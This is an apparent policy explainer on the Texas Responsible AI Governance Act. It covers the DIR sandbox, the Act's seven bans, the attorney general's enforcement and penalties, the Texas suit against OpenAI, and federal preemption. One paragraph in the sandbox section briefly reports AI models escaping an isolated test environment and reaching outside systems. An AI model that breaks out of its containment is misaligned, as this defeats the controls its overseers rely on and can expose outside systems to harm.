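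The Council or the other agency could recommend that DIR remove the company from the programme if the company's system poses an undue risk to public safety or welfare, or breaks federal law or a state law that still applies. Chapter 553 does not say how quickly DIR must decide or whether the company could appeal.

To do this job, the Council would depend heavily on DIR. Companies send their quarterly reports to DIR, and DIR sends its annual report to the legislature. Under Chapter 554, the Council receives reports on the sandbox from DIR, but neither chapter specifies what those reports must contain or how often DIR must send them. If DIR withheld confidential details, the Council might struggle to show that a system was dangerous. The two bodies could address this in their memorandum of understanding.

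DIR must also consult the Council when it creates the sandbox, which it cannot do while the Council has no members. It might reasonably create the sandbox first and ask for the Council's views later, but a cautious agency could wait until members are appointed.

### Which sandbox is in use?

The sandbox for companies may not have opened yet. Government Technology's *DIR Plan Highlights AI, Procurement and Cloud Expansion*, which summarises the agency's strategy for 2027 to 2031, mentions the public-sector sandbox but not the one for companies. Government Technology's report on the August board meeting notes that the Act created a sandbox for private companies, but mentions no applications or participants.

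The work DIR described at that meeting was in the public-sector sandbox, which Senate Bill 1964 created for government bodies. DIR tested the sandbox internally before starting projects with six state agencies. Those projects were at an early stage in August, and several other agencies had expressed interest.

Board members asked Sauerhoff how secure the public-sector sandbox was. In a recent incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, AI models had escaped from an isolated environment during cybersecurity tests and gained access to outside systems. Sauerhoff said DIR restricts access and network traffic in its test environments and can delete an environment and its data after a test. He knew of no AI-related breaches of state systems.

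Some of this work could eventually help companies too. In 2025 DIR expected to spend $2 million a year on cloud computing for the Act's sandbox. Chapter 553 requires DIR to coordinate the sandbox with its other AI programmes so that they can share staff and information.

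## What does the Act forbid, who enforces it, and could federal law override it?

Chapter 552 of the Business and Commerce Code contains the Act's bans, which apply even to companies in the sandbox. Only the attorney general can sue violators, and the Council has no part in enforcement. As of early December 2026, Attorney General Ken Paxton does not appear to have sued anyone under the Act. Congress could override parts of the Act, but the leading federal bill would leave nearly all of it in place.

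### The bans

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), the codified text of Chapter 552, contains seven bans. Five apply to anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product that Texans use, or develops or deploys AI there. The other two apply to state and local government.

| Ban | Who must obey it | Intent the state must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Inciting self-harm, violence or crime | Everyone | Intentionally aiming to incite or encourage it |
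| Impairing rights under the US Constitution | Everyone | Sole intent |
| Unlawful discrimination against a protected class | Everyone, with special rules for insurers and banks | Intent to discriminate unlawfully |
| Making or distributing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes | Everyone | Sole intent |
| Sexual text chats in which a system imitates a child | Everyone | Intentional development or distribution |
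| Social scoring | Government | Intent to assign a score that may lead to unfair treatment or infringe a right |
| Identifying people without consent, from biometric data or images gathered online | Government | Purpose of identifying a specific person, where the gathering would also infringe a right |

The words "sole intent" make two of these bans very narrow. An app that exists only to undress people in photographs without their consent would break the deepfake ban. A general image generator probably would not, even if its developer knew that many customers used it that way, because it has other purposes.

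The ban on impairing constitutional rights may rarely affect companies, because most of those rights restrict only governments and Chapter 552 does not extend them. For example, a private website that uses AI to delete posts does not normally infringe anyone's constitutional right to free speech. The ban would more likely apply to a contractor that built a system for a city solely to silence the city's critics.

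Insurers are exempt from the discrimination ban when they provide insurance services and are already subject to insurance laws on unfair discrimination or unfair practices. The exemption also covers developers of the AI systems they use. Federally insured banks are protected if they comply with "all federal and state banking laws and regulations", so a bank that broke an unrelated banking rule might lose its protection.

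A city would break the ban on social scoring if it used AI to score residents on their overdue library books and then gave low scorers less help with housing. The ban also covers treatment that is out of proportion to the behaviour, even when it occurs in the same context as the behaviour.

The biometric ban is limited because its definition of biometric data excludes data generated from photographs and video, which most facial recognition uses. A police department that matched faces in its own camera footage might be outside the ban. Gathering someone's pictures from social media to identify that person could be covered, but only if doing so infringed a right.

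The biometric section partly applies to private companies, because it also treats any violation of Texas's older biometric privacy law as a violation of the Act. That law requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing fingerprints, voiceprints or face geometry for a commercial purpose. The Act amended it so that a picture's presence online does not by itself count as consent, unless the person in the picture made it public. Another amendment exempts the training of AI systems, except those used to identify specific people.

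Chapter 552 also requires government agencies and health care providers to disclose their use of AI. An agency must tell consumers they are dealing with AI even when this is obvious, though it may do so through a link. Health care providers must make the disclosure to patients by the date treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

### From a complaint to a penalty

Enforcement normally starts with a consumer's complaint on the attorney general's website. A single complaint is enough, according to Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation*. The attorney general may then issue a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over information before any lawsuit. The attorney general can use it to request "high-level" descriptions of the system's purpose, inputs, outputs and safeguards, along with its known limitations. The demand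 can also cover any other documents reasonably necessary to the investigation, so a company could have to reveal much more than high-level descriptions.

If the attorney general decides that someone has broken the law, the office must send a written notice identifying the provisions at issue. Chapter 552 does not require a complaint first, so the attorney general could also act on a news report.

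The notice begins a 60-day cure period, during which the attorney general may not sue. The recipient can avoid a suit by fixing the violation within that time and sending a written statement that it has done so. The statement must also confirm that the recipient has supplied documents showing how it fixed the violation and that it has changed its internal policies to prevent another.

If the recipient does not cure the violation, the attorney general may ask a court for an injunction, legal costs and civil penalties:

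- $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation, or for breaking a promise made in the written statement
- $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that the court finds uncurable
- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues

Suppose an employer deploys a hiring tool to reject older applicants unlawfully. It receives a notice but keeps using the tool unchanged for 30 days after the cure period ends. If the court finds one curable violation, the basic penalty is $10,000 to $12,000. Thirty daily penalties add between $60,000 and $1.2 million, for a total of $70,000 to $1,212,000.

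This calculation assumes that courts will add the daily penalties to the basic one, which is the natural but not certain reading. The total would be much higher if each rejected applicant counted as a separate violation. Chapter 552 does not specify whether they would, or which violations are curable. *Texas Adds New Type of State AI Law to U.S. Regulatory Mix* gives the maximum as $120,000 per violation, but the correct figure is $200,000, before any daily penalties.

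A defendant is not liable if someone else, such as a customer, used its AI system in a prohibited way. It is also not liable if it discovers the violation through testing, through feedback from others, or by following a state agency's guidelines.

A company has another defence if it discovered the violation through an internal review and follows a recognised framework for managing the risks of AI. One such framework is the voluntary guidance published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Some summaries treat compliance with NIST's guidance as a complete defence, leaving out the internal review.

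These discovery defences fit awkwardly with bans on intentional conduct, because people usually know what they intended without running a test. They would be more useful to a company whose managers learned that an employee had secretly built a discriminatory filter. The defences do not require the company to remove the filter, but the attorney general could argue that keeping it was a new, deliberate violation.

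State licensing agencies can add their own sanctions, including the loss of a licence and a penalty of up to $100,000, but only after a court has found a violation and the attorney general has recommended further action. The Council does not receive the complaints or the notices.

### The complaint form and the suit against OpenAI

The Act gave the Texas attorney general until September 1, 2026 to put the complaint form online. A June 2026 test copy of the office's page *Here's what you need to know before you file a complaint* directs complaints about AI systems to its general privacy form, which suggests that the office planned to meet the deadline with an existing form. The page does not mention the Act, but it warns people that their complaints are open to the public and that they may never hear back.

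Senate Bill 1964 requires the attorney general to set up a similar web page with DIR. According to Counsel Stack's *Artificial Intelligence System Complaint Web Page* (2025), complaints filed there must go to DIR, and the people who file them may ask DIR for an explanation. The Act does not give complainants that right. One form could serve both laws if the attorney general's office sorted the complaints correctly.

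The Act lets the attorney general issue investigative demands only in response to complaints made through the form. Before the form existed, the attorney general could send notices under the Act but probably could not use the Act's investigative power, though the office has similar powers under other laws.

Paxton brought his largest AI case under laws other than TRAIGA. On October 23, 2026, he sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Collin County. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the petition has two counts, one under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, the state's main consumer protection law, and one under the SCOPE Act, which protects children online. Press accounts of the petition do not mention TRAIGA.

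Texas alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot promoted self-harm and gave unreliable answers, and that the free version has no age checks. OpenAI said it continually improves ChatGPT's safeguards and wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The allegations about self-harm resemble the Act's first ban, but the state would have had to prove that OpenAI intentionally aimed to encourage it, not just that the company was careless. A deception case can rest on the difference between what a company promised and what it delivered. Bracewell and Syed (2026) explain in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* that the state even argues it need not show that anyone relied on a false statement or was harmed by it.

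Another likely reason is that two of the incidents in the petition, a Texas teenager's death and a shooting at Florida State University, happened in 2025, before the Act took effect. The Act would also have given OpenAI 60 days to fix the problem and avoid a suit. The deceptive trade practices law normally requires only seven days' warning, and a company can still be sued if it stops the conduct within that week.

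Money is a less convincing explanation. Texas is seeking up to $10,000 for each deceptive practice, less than the Act's minimum penalty for an uncurable violation. But it is also asking the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and to make OpenAI get an independent evaluator's approval before releasing new models in Texas. Even HB 1709 would not have required such approval.

The choice of law is weak evidence that the Act is useless, because Paxton already favoured consumer protection law. He used it against Netflix, Meta and WhatsApp in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026). PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026) reports that attorneys general in other states are also applying older laws to AI. Paxton may also have sent notices under the Act that nobody has made public, since it does not require him to publish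 them.

Giving one official nearly exclusive power to enforce the Act also creates a political risk. Paxton was running for the US Senate when he sued OpenAI. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, noted that Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, was helping to fund Paxton's campaign. Users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, had made sexual deepfakes, including of children, but Texas had taken no action against Musk. Grok has many uses, so the "sole intent" test would make a case under the Act's deepfake ban difficult, and the lack of action does not show favouritism. But if an attorney general ignored a violation, no private citizen or other agency could sue under the Act.

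### City rules and the push for a federal override

The Act overrides any rule "regarding the use of artificial intelligence systems" that a city, county or other local body adopts. If Austin required landlords to tell tenants when AI had screened their applications, its ordinance would have no effect.

Read literally, the Act's preemption of local rules could also override a city's rules on how its own employees use chatbots. But Senate Bill 1964 requires local governments to adopt the state's code of ethics for AI, so courts would probably avoid that reading. The argument for preempting local rules is that a company should not have to follow different AI rules in every Texas city. Supporters of federal preemption make the same argument about states, including Texas.

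Congress came close to blocking state AI laws in 2025. In May the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many of them. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led work on a Senate version that tied a moratorium to federal broadband money, and negotiators later shortened the moratorium to five years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it from the bill.

Abbott had signed the Act nine days earlier, with a statement that addressed federal funding. The statement did not change the law, which has no provision suspending its bans if enforcing them would cost Texas federal money.

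President Donald Trump then tried to discourage state regulation without Congress. His Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, directed the US attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). These funds are what remains after a state has paid for its broadband networks. Texas could lose a lot of money, because its original allocation of about $3.3 billion was the largest of any state.

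In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy. In it, the FTC argues that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state law. EPIC is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state law. The FTC's position is a little stronger than the president's, since state law must give way when it conflicts with a valid federal law. But courts decide whether there is a conflict, and a policy statement does not bind them.

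The administration can still put pressure on states without winning in court. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on notices to consumers. The suits may not have been decisive, because Colorado had already delayed the original law in 2025 after businesses complained. The Justice Department does not appear to have challenged the Texas Act.

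The leading proposal in Congress comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that their June draft would have overridden some state laws for three years. Their bill, H.R. 9925, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It would preserve generally applicable laws, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors and states' rules on their own purchasing.

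On November 19 Trahan proposed amending the bill to preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January, which makes this version more likely to advance there. Courts or a federal agency would then have the difficult job of deciding which state laws are "more protective".

Supporters of a national standard argue that one state's rules can affect a product sold everywhere, and that small companies are the least able to afford complying with 50 different sets of rules. Opponents reply that Congress has not passed a general AI law, so blocking state laws would leave many harms without specific rules. The argument about compliance costs is a weak objection to the Act, because most companies do not need an expensive programme to avoid deliberate discrimination or incitement.

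### Which parts of the Act are most exposed?

H.R. 9925 would barely affect the Act, which does not require developers to publish risk reports, hire auditors or report incidents. The federal bill would have been much more likely to override the developer reporting requirements in HB 1709. A company might argue that the attorney general's investigative demands count as risk disclosure, but those demands are part of an investigation rather than a standing duty.

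The FTC's theory also applies poorly to the discrimination ban. The executive order objected to state laws that might push companies to alter truthful outputs to avoid a disparate impact, but under the Act, a disparate impact alone does not prove a violation.

A broad moratorium like the one the House passed in 2025 would be a greater threat to the Act. It would most endanger the bans that apply to private developers, especially those on incitement and on impairing constitutional rights. The bans on sexual material involving children would be safer, because federal proposals have often exempted child protection.

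The First Amendment is a separate threat to the Act. In July 2026 xAI challenged a Minnesota law against "nudification" technology, which generates realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September a federal judge refused to block the law, and xAI appealed.

The ruling offers Texas limited reassurance. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm, and these reasons would not protect another state's law. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge also found that the balance of interests favoured Minnesota "heavily".

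Texas's deepfake ban should be easier to defend than Minnesota's law because it covers only systems built or distributed solely for unlawful material. The ban on sexual chats that imitate a child is probably more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because it applies to text alone and the First Amendment protects some fictional writing about sex even when it is offensive. Chapter 552 may not be read to restrict free speech, so a court could narrow the ban instead of striking it down.

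The Act's limits on government use of AI are among the provisions that federal law is least likely to override. Trump's order asked for a federal law that would leave states free to regulate their own use of AI, and Congress has little reason to overturn Texas's ban on social scoring by government.

Federal law is even less likely to override the Council, because the Council imposes no duties that a federal law could displace. The Constitution also generally prevents Congress from ordering a state to run or abolish its own advisory bodies. But federal law could stop Texas from acting on some of the Council's advice. If H.R. 9925 passed in its original form, the Council could still recommend that Texas require safety audits of AI developers, but the legislature could not impose them.
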